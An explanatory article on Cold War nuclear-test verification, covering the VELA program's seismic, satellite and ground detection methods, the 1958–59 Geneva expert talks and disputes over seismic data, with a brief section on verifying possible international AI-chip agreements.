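# VELA, Cold War verification, and whether rival powers can agree on proof of compliance

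## What does it mean to verify a treaty?

In arms control, verification is the process of judging whether another state is keeping an agreement. It developed as a field during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear tests and missiles without trusting each other to observe them. Much of its science came from VELA, an American research program that began in 1959 and developed ways to detect nuclear explosions underground, in the atmosphere and in space. More recently, researchers have asked how much of that experience would apply to an international agreement limiting the use of AI chips, with the United States and China as the rivals.

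Each country usually assumes, as a precaution, that the others would cheat if they felt sure enough of getting away with it, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress. A treaty's value to each party therefore depends heavily on what that party can find out about the others. The inspecting side seeks proof that the inspected side is complying, and in the US-Soviet treaties each state played both roles.

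Monitoring means collecting data about what another state is doing, and governments do it with or without a treaty. Verification is broader because it also compares those data with a rule.

### From a signal to a verdict

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 guide for members of Congress, divides the process into five components: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation, and the resolution of any dispute. Seismologists split analysis into detecting an event and identifying what it was, because these are different problems. Once the treaty's text is settled, accusing a party of a violation therefore takes four steps: collecting data, detecting an event, identifying it, and judging whether it breaks a rule.

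One small explosion illustrates all four steps. On 11 July 1985 the Soviet Union set off a charge of 0.25 kilotons (kt), equal to 250 tons of TNT, at its test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. An array of seismometers in Norway, 3,800 kilometers away, picked it up. The first step is recording, and seismometers record every motion of the ground, including faint shaking from wind, ocean waves and traffic. Detection was easy because the signal was about thirty times as strong as this background noise. Identification relies on the physical differences between explosions and earthquakes. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in all directions, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of crust slip past each other and produce more shearing motion. Location also helps, and these waves came from a known nuclear test site.

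The fourth step needed a treaty. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set a limit of 150 kt, and both governments considered themselves bound by it, although the US Senate had not yet approved it. A quarter of a kiloton was legal. Under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, the same seismogram would be evidence of a violation. (A treaty with a size limit also calls for an estimate of the explosion's energy, or yield, and near the limit that estimate can become the whole dispute.)

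In a more recent case, monitors detected seismic events but have not identified their cause. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the 1996 treaty's monitoring network, confirmed that its stations had detected two very small ones in western China, twelve seconds apart, on 22 June 2020. The network can identify nuclear tests of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reported that US officials say a Chinese nuclear test took place at that moment. China denies it, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

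Collecting, detecting and identifying are largely technical work. Specialists who disagree can compare sources, look for more data and often narrow the gap, though the Congressional Research Service warns that extra data can also create confusion if they are unreliable or conflict with what the analysts already have. The same guide describes judging compliance as "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", because the treaty may not spell out which activities comply with it and the information will almost certainly contain doubts that analysis could not remove. Political leaders have to decide whether an ambiguous activity matters and whether it puts their own country at unacceptable risk. If they conclude that the other side has broken the treaty, they must also choose a response, which can range from privately asking for an explanation to changing their own forces or withdrawing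 from the treaty.

The Office of Technology Assessment observed that the people who can assess a monitoring system's capabilities are generally not those officially responsible for weighing a treaty's risks and benefits. A seismologist can estimate the odds that a given tremor was a bomb, but seismic data can't settle whether those odds justify ending an agreement. How much uncertainty a government should accept was the subject of a long argument during the Cold War.

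### National technical means and on-site inspection

National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars, seismometers and other remote sensors, which it uses without the other side's help. The phrase entered US-Soviet agreements with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, according to *Verification*, a book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Both superpowers would have run these systems for intelligence even without a treaty.

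In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors enter the inspected side's territory to visit the site of a suspected violation or a declared activity. Unlike satellites, inspectors need permission, so inspections take place only where a treaty provides for them. Treaties can also provide for observation posts outside a factory, or sensors that remain after the inspectors leave. They can require each side to declare what it has and where, which gives inspectors something to check. New START, the US-Russian treaty of 2010, combined such declarations with inspections. In its first eleven months, the two countries exchanged more than 1,700 notifications, and the United States conducted 16 inspections in Russia while Russia conducted 17 in the United States.

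The main tools for verifying a treaty depend on what it limits. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sorted nuclear treaties into three groups. For test bans, distant sensors detect the waves and airborne particles that an explosion releases. The first treaties limiting US and Soviet missiles relied largely on satellite images, and later ones added declarations and inspections. In the third group, most states have promised never to build nuclear weapons, and international inspectors regularly check each state's accounts of its uranium and plutonium.

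Inspection is risky for the inspected side because data that help prove compliance may also reveal other things. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes the verification value of information from its intelligence value. Details of a missile's performance, for example, might greatly interest an adversary but have no bearing on a treaty that limits only the number of missiles. During the American debate over New START, some critics doubted that inspectors would see enough of Russia's forces, and others worried that Russian inspectors would learn too much about American ones.

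### False alarms and missed violations

Any method of identification can raise a false alarm over an innocent event or miss a violation. The US National Academies, writing about the new test ban in 1997, called for research to reduce both errors. Because innocent events vastly outnumber violations, an alarm from even a very good method is much less conclusive than the method's accuracy suggests.

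Here is an illustrative case with invented numbers. A method flags 99% of nuclear explosions and wrongly flags 1% of earthquakes. In one year a country has 1,000 earthquakes, and its government carries out one secret test. The method flags about 10 earthquakes (1% of 1,000) and very probably the test (0.99 of a test, on average), so about 11 events look suspicious. The chance that any one of them is the test is

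0.99 ÷ (10 + 0.99) ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. A government that made an accusation at every flag would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

The figure of 1,000 earthquakes is roughly realistic. *Identifying Seismic Events*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's study, lists about 183 earthquakes a year in Soviet land areas of body-wave magnitude (mb) 4.0 and above, 500 of mb 3.5 and above, and 1,400 of mb 3.0 and above. Body-wave magnitude measures an event's size from waves that travel through the Earth's interior. At a constant 1% error rate, extending monitoring from mb 4.0 down to mb 3.0 would raise false alarms from about 2 a year to 14. The error rate would probably rise too, because small events produce poorer signals and a secret tester might muffle or disguise the explosion.

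No single seismic method is completely reliable, so analysts get better results by applying several in turn. The Office of Technology Assessment found that over 90% of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep for a nuclear explosion or in an implausible place for one. If depth and location rule out 900 of the 1,000 imaginary earthquakes before analysts apply the 99% method, the remaining 100 produce one false alarm, and a flagged event now has about an even chance of being the test. On-site inspection helps for the same statistical reason, because it adds a different kind of evidence about the few events that remain.

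The 9% also assumes one secret test a year, and the two sides are likely to disagree about that number. An analyst who thinks the other government tests once in ten years should put the chance at about 1%, while one who suspects ten tests a year should put it at about 50%. Both can accept the same seismogram, earthquake count and error rates and still disagree about how likely a flagged event is to be a secret test.

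Monitors can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before they flag an event, but then they miss more real tests. Choosing the cutoff means deciding which mistake would be worse, so this seemingly technical choice brings a little of the political judgment into the third step. The inspecting side has reason to worry about both errors, while an inspected side that is keeping the treaty has to worry only about false alarms.

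### The agreements and where they stand

Eight agreements recur in these disputes. All were between Washington and Moscow alone, except the multilateral test bans of 1963 and 1996.

| Agreement | What it limited | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Yes |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Numbers of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles on land and at sea | No; expired in 1977 |
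| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defenses against long-range ballistic missiles | No; the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground weapon tests above 150 kt | Yes, since 1990 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | No; the United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), 1991 | Long-range missiles and bombers, and the warheads counted against them | No; expired in December 2009 |
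| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | No; it has never entered into force |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers on each side | No; expired in February 2026 |

The two surviving agreements both concern testing. New START was the last agreement limiting the American and Russian arsenals, as The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) reported. Its verification broke down before its limits expired. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, which stopped inspections and exchanges of information, but he pledged to respect the warhead ceiling, according to NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires*. For the treaty's last three years, each side had to rely mostly on its own satellites to check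 that the other was keeping to the limits.

The 1996 treaty, by contrast, has a working monitoring system but no legal force. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT") puts the planned network at 337 facilities, of which more than 90% are in service. To take effect, the treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported.

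China never joined the 1963 treaty, so neither of the two agreements still in force binds it. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement included no steps toward limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

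### AI chips and training runs

An agreement on AI would have different things to count. AI chips are processors specialized for the arithmetic behind modern AI, and a data center is a building that houses them, often by the thousand, with the power and cooling they need. A training run is the computation that creates or improves an AI model. Its training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) put the training compute of that year's most powerful systems at about 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros, and considered agreements that would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute or data centers above a set capacity. The main reasons for focusing on hardware, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier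 AI*, are that advanced AI needs a great deal of it, large installations are hard to hide, and chips are harder to copy than data and algorithms. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Heat and electricity use may be enough to detect a large data center from outside. Identifying what it is doing is harder, and the Board cautions that even a tamper-detecting power meter on the chips could not verify what they are computing.

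## What was VELA and what could it detect?

The United States began VELA because new data had cast doubt on a plan for monitoring a nuclear test ban. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and outlined a worldwide network of monitoring stations. Seismic data from American underground tests in Nevada that autumn suggested that the network would identify fewer small explosions than the scientists had expected. James Killian, President Dwight Eisenhower's science adviser, then asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner how much the network could be improved without adding staffed stations.

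Berkner's Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959) met in Washington on 6 and 7 January. Its members pointed out that the Geneva plan relied mainly on a single clue, the direction the ground first moves. They considered thirteen possible improvements and picked four that looked practical: recording slow surface waves, adding unmanned stations, placing about 100 seismometers at each main station instead of 10, and putting seismometers in deep holes. They also complained that seismology had received less support than many other sciences. According to a March summary, *Memorandum for Killian* (1959), the panel wanted a centrally directed research program, field trials of equipment and a series of experimental explosions, some of them probably nuclear. A second panel, on high-altitude detection, asked for engineering work on a system to detect tests in space and for more measurements of the natural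 radiation there.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Pentagon had created only in 1958, was chosen to run VELA. The choice affected who would believe the program's results. The Atomic Energy Commission built the bombs, and some of its leaders bitterly opposed any limit on testing. The Air Force already operated a classified system for detecting foreign tests, and its specialists knew far more seismology than anyone at ARPA. But classified findings would have been of little use in a public debate or a negotiation, and the White House wanted a program open enough for Soviet scientists to see the results.

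The Defense Department started the program on 2 September 1959, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), and ARPA Order 102 followed a few weeks later. Under the order, ARPA paid the Air Force to research monitoring, so the specialists who had lost control of the program still did much of its work, and some of them resented the arrangement for years.

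Bates (1961), in *Vela Uniform*, put spending on the underground part at $10 million in its first fiscal year and at a rate of about $66 million a year in the next, which made it the largest earth-science project in the country. Spending can't have stayed at that rate for long, because the National Research Council gives a total of $202 million for seismology before 1970, and $66 million a year would have used that up in about three years. ARPA's annual budget for seismic research fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979.

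ARPA divided VELA into three parts. Vela Uniform dealt with underground explosions, Vela Hotel used satellites to look for explosions in space, and Vela Sierra looked for high-altitude explosions from the ground.

### Vela Uniform: seismographs, arrays and test shots

In 1959 the world's seismic observatories used different instruments, many of them old, so seismologists could not reliably compare the size of a wave recorded in one country with its size in another. The Berkner panel wanted new instruments in the existing stations within a year, even if the United States had to supply them alone. ARPA paid for 125 standard sets in some forty countries. Each set recorded both the fast vibrations of waves that travel through the Earth's interior and the slower vibrations of waves that travel along its surface. About a hundred stations were running by the mid-1960s.

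This was the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, a research network rather than an alarm system. Universities and observatories ran the stations for their own purposes, and any seismologist could obtain copies of the records. The network contributed indirectly but greatly to monitoring, because seismologists could see what thousands of ordinary earthquakes looked like on identical instruments.

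Arrays were meant to pick out small events from background noise. An array is a group of seismometers. A computer shifts their recordings in time so that a wave from a chosen direction lines up, then adds them together. The signal grows in proportion to the number of instruments, N, while noise that is unrelated between instruments grows only as √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by √N. Going from 10 instruments to 100 should therefore improve it by √10, or about 3.2. The Panel on Seismic Improvement expected a factor of only 1.5 to 2.5. Its instruments would have shared a square three kilometers wide, and seismometers that close together pick up some of the same noise.

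ARPA also tried a much larger design, the Large Aperture Seismic Array in Montana, which it finished in 1965 with 525 seismometers spread over an area about 200 kilometers across. Late that year, before anyone had analyzed much of the data, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave preliminary approval to a worldwide system of ten to twelve such arrays. The plan lasted less than a year. An outside review in the fall of 1966 found that the Montana array reduced noise less than its supporters had forecast and had produced no breakthrough in identification. The reviewers thought a network of smaller stations would work at least as well for much less money. ARPA kept the array for research and later added large arrays in Norway and Alaska.

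Vela Uniform also included seven nuclear explosions of its own between 1963 and 1971. American seismologists knew the exact time, place and size of these shots, which they could not reliably know for foreign tests, so they could measure the error in their methods. The first, Shoal, took place in granite in October 1963, in a part of Nevada with frequent earthquakes, which let them compare the explosion with earthquakes nearby. Long Shot, in 1965, was an explosion of about 80 kt under Amchitka Island in Alaska. Using data from distant stations, seismologists located it more than 20 kilometers from its true position, a serious error for anyone planning to send inspectors, because rock beneath the Aleutian Islands carries seismic waves faster than the standard tables gave. The Salmon and Sterling shots, in a Mississippi salt dome, tested whether a cavity could muffle an explosion.

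### How seismologists tell an explosion from an earthquake

Depth is the simplest test. Nobody can bury a bomb 30 kilometers down, so an event at that depth is an earthquake. To measure depth from far away, seismologists look for an echo. Some of the energy travels upward from the source, bounces off the surface and follows the direct wave to the station. For an earthquake 30 kilometers deep, in rock that carries the wave at about 6.5 kilometers a second, the extra trip up and back takes roughly

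2 × 30 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 9 seconds

and the echo stands out clearly. For a bomb one kilometer down, the delay is well under a second and the echo merges with the direct wave. Shallow earthquakes have the same problem, so they survive this test along with the explosions.

The Geneva plan relied mainly on first motion to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward, so its first wave should move the ground up at every station, whereas an earthquake's first motion is upward in some directions and downward in others. One clear downward motion is therefore enough to rule out an explosion. Upward motion at every station is weaker evidence for one, because the stations may all lie in directions where an earthquake's first motion is also upward. The method also needs a clear recording of the very start of the signal, which is often its weakest part and can be hidden by noise in a small event.

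The third method compares body-wave magnitude (mb) with surface-wave magnitude (Ms), which is based on waves that travel along the surface, usually those with a period of about 20 seconds. An explosion is compact and abrupt, so it puts little energy into these waves. An earthquake with the same mb breaks a larger area over a longer time and generates much stronger surface waves.

Suppose an explosion and a shallow earthquake both measure mb 5.0, so they appear equal in size from their body waves alone. The explosion might typically have an Ms of about 3.6 and the earthquake an Ms of about 4.8. Magnitude scales are logarithmic, so the difference of 1.2 means the earthquake's surface waves are 10^1.2, or about 16, times as large.

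Berkner's panel considered surface waves promising in 1959, though it had very few examples. It conservatively estimated that they could identify at least 25% of earthquakes equivalent to explosions of 5 kt or more. One technique compared surface waves that shake the ground from side to side (Love waves) with those that roll it up and down and back and forth (Rayleigh waves). A perfectly symmetrical explosion would produce no Love waves. According to the panel's figures, a single station within 3,500 kilometers could use this comparison to identify about 10% of events of 5 to 23 kt as earthquakes. The ratio of mb to Ms, which seismologists worked out during the 1960s with the help of the new long-period instruments, proved far more effective.

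All the panel's percentages are for recognizing earthquakes. Monitoring worked largely by elimination, so a secret test would be among the events that nobody had identified as natural. That left plenty of room for argument about small events. An explosion of mb 4.0 may produce surface waves too faint for a distant station to measure. Their absence is useful evidence of an explosion only if an earthquake of the same mb would have produced measurable waves.

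### Vela Hotel: watching for tests in space

A nuclear explosion in space makes no seismic waves. It is so hot that it gives off almost all its energy as X-rays, along with gamma rays and neutrons. This radiation spreads in every direction through space, but the atmosphere absorbs nearly all of it before it can reach the ground. According to *Cold War watchmen* (Grant, 2020), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, physicists there built detectors for all three kinds of radiation. The Sandia laboratory supplied the electronics that processed the signals, and the company TRW built the satellites.

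Each of the early satellites had twenty faces and an X-ray detector at each of its twelve corners. Another eighteen detectors inside recorded gamma rays and neutrons, according to *Vela*, a reference page on the satellites. The satellites flew in pairs on opposite sides of the Earth, about 100,000 kilometers up, so that together they could monitor the whole planet and the space around it.

Recording several kinds of radiation helped prevent false alarms. The Sun also emits bursts of X-rays, but they last for minutes, while a bomb's X-ray pulse lasts about a millionth of a second. The order in which the radiation arrives also helps identify a bomb. X-rays and gamma rays cross 100,000 kilometers in a third of a second, while a bomb's fastest neutrons, which move at about a sixth of the speed of light, take about two seconds.

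The harder problem was that physicists knew little about what else in space might trigger a detector. Some instruments aboard measured only the natural background. The most famous false alarms were brief flashes of gamma rays that came from neither the Earth nor the Sun. The discovery of these gamma-ray bursts led to a new branch of astronomy.

Sources disagree about when the satellites first flew. Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023) gives the launch date as 16 October 1963, six days after the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect. *VELA* (1993), an article in the journal *Acta Astronautica*, also has the first pair reaching orbit six days after the treaty took effect. Grant gives 17 October. A launch late in the evening in Florida would fall on the 17th by Universal Time, which probably explains the difference. DARPA's *Vela*, a page from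 ARPA's successor agency, puts the launch three days after the treaty was signed, which can't be right because the signing was on 5 August, ten weeks before the date in Sandia Lab News.

The satellites did better than their planners had hoped. Rockets failed so often at the time that ARPA had scheduled ten satellites just to test whether the idea was feasible. The first pair was enough to show that it was, and by mid-1965 it had lasted three times as long as its designers had required. ARPA then spread out the remaining launches and improved the detectors between them. It launched twelve satellites in all, the last pair in 1970, at a cost of about $155 million by that year. The last one was still working when its operators switched it off in September 1984.

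### The double flash

The early satellites were built to detect explosions in space, but most tests had taken place in the air or underground. Starting with the fourth pair, launched in April 1967, the satellites also monitored the atmosphere. Sandia Lab News reports that Sandia added detectors for the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy, and optical sensors called bhangmeters. (DARPA's page credits the first pair with both, which is a second mistake.) A bhangmeter records how the brightness of a flash changes over fractions of a millisecond, rather than taking a picture, and analysts look for a curve with two peaks.

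The flash has two peaks because the shock wave temporarily hides the hottest gas. X-rays from the bomb heat the nearby air until it glows, producing the first peak in less than a millisecond. The glowing ball expands and drives a shock wave ahead of it. Air in the shock becomes so hot that it is both luminous and opaque, so an observer sees the surface of the shock but not the much hotter gas inside. The shock cools as it spreads, and the light dims even though the fireball is still growing. Eventually the air in the shock cools enough to become transparent again. Light from the hot interior then escapes, and the brightness climbs to a second peak, which lasts much longer and carries nearly all the energy of the flash.

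The timing depends on the yield. For an explosion of W kilotons in the lower atmosphere, a standard approximation is

time of the dimmest point ≈ 0.0025 × W^0.5 seconds

time of the second peak ≈ 0.042 × W^0.44 seconds

The light from a 1-kiloton nuclear explosion dips after 2.5 milliseconds and peaks again after 42. For a 20-kiloton explosion, the times are about 11 and 160 milliseconds. Lightning can be very bright, but it rarely produces two peaks with the right shape and spacing. An explosion in space produces no double flash because there is no air around it, so the satellites also needed X-ray detectors.

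A double flash is strong evidence of a nuclear explosion, though something else might produce a similar signal. After a Vela satellite recorded a double flash in September 1979, US officials searched data from several other satellite systems, according to the National Security Archive. The cause of the flash is still disputed.

### Vela Sierra: watching from the ground

In ARPA's own division of the work, Sierra used instruments on the Earth's surface to look for explosions at high altitude, mainly by optical and radio methods. ARPA merged it with Hotel around 1964. Secondary accounts mistakenly link Sierra to satellites. The reference page *Vela* describes it as a set of advanced satellites for detecting atmospheric tests, and an old encyclopedia entry, *Project Vela*, says the later satellites took over Sierra's objectives. The later satellites did watch the atmosphere, which probably explains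 how Sierra's name became attached to them.

*The Los Alamos air fluorescence detection system* (Westervelt and Hoerlin, 1965) describes one of the ground-based methods. X-rays from a distant explosion stop in the upper atmosphere and make the air there glow, and an instrument on the ground can detect the glow. Grant writes that the atmosphere rules out ground-based detection, but this is true only of detecting the X-rays directly.

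The method depends on the flash staying sharp, because a flash spread out over time could fade into the background. The glowing layer is tens of kilometers thick, and light needs about 100 microseconds to cross 30 kilometers. But the X-rays and the light they cause both travel downward at the speed of light, so along the direct line to the explosion, light from the top of the layer reaches the ground together with light from the bottom. Cloud and daylight could still interfere with such a faint glow, though they don't affect an X-ray detector in orbit.

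### How small a test could VELA detect?

VELA's detection limits depended on the satellite and on where the explosion took place. According to Grant, who gives no yield for the range, the first satellites could detect an explosion in space up to 200 million miles away, about twice the distance to the Sun. They had this ability from October 1963. The detectors of April 1967 could also detect explosions deep in the atmosphere and, according to Sandia Lab News, shielded explosions and those behind the Moon. *VELA* reports that the satellites had returned data from about 40 events by 1984. The sensors had real explosions to record because France and China, which had not signed the 1963 treaty, tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

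Progress in monitoring underground tests was slower and harder to express as one number. When ARPA expanded Vela Uniform in 1960, it aimed for a markedly better capability within two years, according to Bates. The Berkner panel had thought in 1959 that surface waves would help for explosions of about 5 kt and above. To reach 1 kt, it suggested adding unmanned stations 170 kilometers apart to a grid of main stations 1,000 kilometers apart. That comes to (1,000 ÷ 170)², or about 35 extra stations for each main one. The panel expected a 1 kt explosion to give a readable first motion at nine of these stations on average.

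Many of those stations would have stood on Soviet soil. By 1963 American policy had shifted toward national systems, and Vela Uniform put more effort into recording from thousands of kilometers away. This approach had advanced far enough by 1985 for the Norwegian array to detect a quarter-kiloton Soviet test, though the tester had made no apparent effort to hide it. Berkner's panel had already judged, in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* (Berkner 1959), that the most promising way to hide an underground test was to design the chamber around the bomb so that it weakened the distant signal. A detection threshold for ordinary explosions in hard rock is therefore a poor guide to how large a test a determined cheater could hide.

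### An American system

VELA's political effect in Washington is easier to document than its effect in Moscow. Robert Sproull, who became ARPA's director in September 1963, recalled in an interview, DARPA's *Dr. Robert Sproull* (2006), that his first task was to help the Joint Chiefs of Staff prepare testimony on the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The Chiefs wanted assurance that the United States could detect violations, and ARPA's projects supplied much of it. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September, three weeks before the first Vela satellites were launched. Part of the assurance was therefore a prediction about equipment not yet tested in orbit. The prediction proved correct, but senators had to rely on the word of American scientists. Jih (2024), in *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban*, credits the research program with providing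 the technical basis for all US test-ban negotiations.

In December 1965 an American engineering journal published unclassified data from the first six satellites in a special issue on test detection. Ian Strong, a Los Alamos physicist, told Grant that his colleagues approved because Soviet scientists were good enough to see that the instruments would work. He added that the Russians never cheated. If so, VELA may have deterred them, but their compliance does not show that it did. Herbert York, who had been the Pentagon's research chief when the program began, thought that tests behind the Moon or the Sun were impractical and that the Soviet Union would never have attempted them.

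Publishing the designs could persuade Soviet physicists that the detectors worked, but it could not bind their government. The United States chose the sensors, set the alarm levels and interpreted the data, and the 1963 treaty contains no provisions on verification. If a satellite had recorded a Soviet explosion in space, the United States could have protested or withdrawn from the treaty, but the Soviet Union had never agreed to accept a Vela reading as evidence.

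## Why did experts agree on test-ban monitoring in 1958 when governments could not in 1963?

In the 1950s the Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear tests first and arrange monitoring later, while the United States wanted a control system before it gave up testing. To get around this deadlock, President Eisenhower proposed in April 1958 that scientists from both sides study how to detect violations. He called such studies "necessary preliminaries" to political decisions. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) says that the two governments understood this phrase differently. Soviet leaders took the technical talks to be a formality before a treaty, while American leaders expected them to show whether a treaty was feasible.

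The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Its members agreed that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal most explosions in the air, and that sound would reveal those in the ocean. Underground explosions were harder to detect because only seismic waves would reach a distant station, and the experts had data from just one fully contained nuclear explosion, the 1.7 kt Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957.

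### The system the experts designed

The number of monitoring stations, or control posts, depended on how small an explosion they had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to 1 kt or more would take about 650. They wanted five posts to record a clear first motion from each event. Yevgeny Fedorov, the head of the Soviet delegation, indicated that his country would not accept that many posts. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, then suggested 160 to 170 posts and a threshold of 5 kt, and both sides recommended a system based on his plan.

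*Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for the CIA, describes the planned monitoring system. Posts would stand about 1,000 kilometers apart in earthquake regions and farther apart elsewhere, each with about 30 specialists, and about ten ships would cover the oceans. The system would identify at least 90% of seismic events equivalent to 5 kt or more, but only a small percentage of those equivalent to 1 kt. Inspectors would visit the sites of unidentified events of 5 kt or more. Soviet experts expected about 20 of these events a year, and American experts expected about 100.

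Seismic data would locate an event to within about five miles, so inspectors would have to search almost 80 square miles for recent tunnels, excavations and test equipment. If they found something suspicious, they might still have to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample to prove a violation.

The Soviet delegation made concessions to reach this agreement. It had calculated that 130 posts would be enough for a 5 kt threshold but accepted the Western figure. After weeks of delay, it also agreed that aircraft could collect debris over a country's own territory with foreign observers aboard. Scoville concluded that the Soviets would concede if the West presented a sound technical position and held to it.

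The experts had agreed on what a monitoring system could do, but had left open some of the hardest questions about how to run it. The Western delegates wanted every suspicious unidentified event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet delegates wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. The experts had also not discussed deliberate evasion, as the physicist Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, complained. By February 1959, the staffing of the monitoring posts was in dispute too. The N.Z. Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva* reports that the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin rejected international crews for posts in countries without nuclear weapons, such as India and Sweden.

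### Hardtack II and the quarrel over numbers

The Nevada tests that cast doubt on the Geneva plan took place in October 1958, two months after the experts went home, as part of the Hardtack II series. Their seismic waves were only about 60% as strong as the Rainier data had led American scientists to expect, and the first motion was harder to make out. A weaker signal makes a bomb of a given yield resemble a smaller, and therefore more common, earthquake. American seismologists concluded that the experts' findings about 5 kt explosions actually applied to explosions of about 20 kt.

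Senior US officials discussed the problem at the end of December. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that they felt obliged to reopen the question of underground tests. Their draft treaty provided for inspecting every unidentified event above 5 kt, so the new data greatly increased the number of inspections they would be asking Moscow to accept. Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, asked how airtight a control system had to be. A Defense Department official replied that random inspections would protect the country fairly well, but nobody at the meeting named a probability of detection that would be good enough.

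The US delegate in Geneva gave Tsarapkin the news on 5 January 1959. Soon afterward Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the system would probably be unable to distinguish 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year worldwide from a 5 kt explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. The experts had estimated 20 to 100 worldwide.

Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the Hardtack data. When Soviet scientists finally discussed them in November and December 1959, the two delegations argued about almost everything. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth studied the transcripts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. Fedorov treated the 1958 report as binding because it was the technical foundation for the ban his government wanted. His colleagues objected that the American seismographs were not the type the report specified. James Fisk,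 who led the American delegation, answered that no existing instrument met the specification, including the Soviet ones.

Soviet and American scientists also disagreed about which readings to use. Seismic waves are weak between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 kilometers from an explosion because of how they bend inside the Earth. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to leave out stations in this "shadow zone", but the Americans insisted on averaging all the data. For Blanca, the largest of the underground shots, the Soviet average was magnitude 5.1 and the American average was 4.8.

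From such averages each side fitted a formula linking magnitude, M, to yield in kilotons, Y:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas give nearly the same magnitudes for a 20 kt explosion, 4.95 and 5.07, but 3.65 and 4.2 for a 1 kt explosion. The sides therefore disagreed most about small explosions, and the Soviet scientists had excluded the readings from the smaller shots. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a 1 kt explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000, while the Soviets first said 7,400 and then 3,000.

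Each scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the American team included supporters of a test ban such as the physicist Hans Bethe. Barth found no evidence in the transcripts that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the Americans had no instructions to stress disagreement. The experts agreed when they had one explosion to study and a general report to write, but they split once new data had obvious consequences for the treaty, so it isn't quite right to say that experts could agree and governments could not.

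Later measurements favored the Soviet estimates. Romney had thought that about 20,000 earthquakes a year were of magnitude 4 or greater, but Richards and Zavales give a modern figure of about 7,500. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. Combined with later formulas for the two main test sites, these figures imply that about 9,000 earthquakes a year are larger than a 1 kt explosion in Nevada and about 2,700 are larger than one at Semipalatinsk. The Soviet figure of 3,000 was therefore about right for Semipalatinsk, though this was partly luck, because in 1959 the Soviet Union had never tested a nuclear weapon underground. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that almost all earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China could be distinguished from a 5 kt explosion.

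### Hiding an explosion in a cavity

The second setback for the 1958 agreement was a theory of how to cheat. Albert Latter, Richard's brother and a physicist at the RAND Corporation, worked out with colleagues that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling, would make its seismic signal much weaker.

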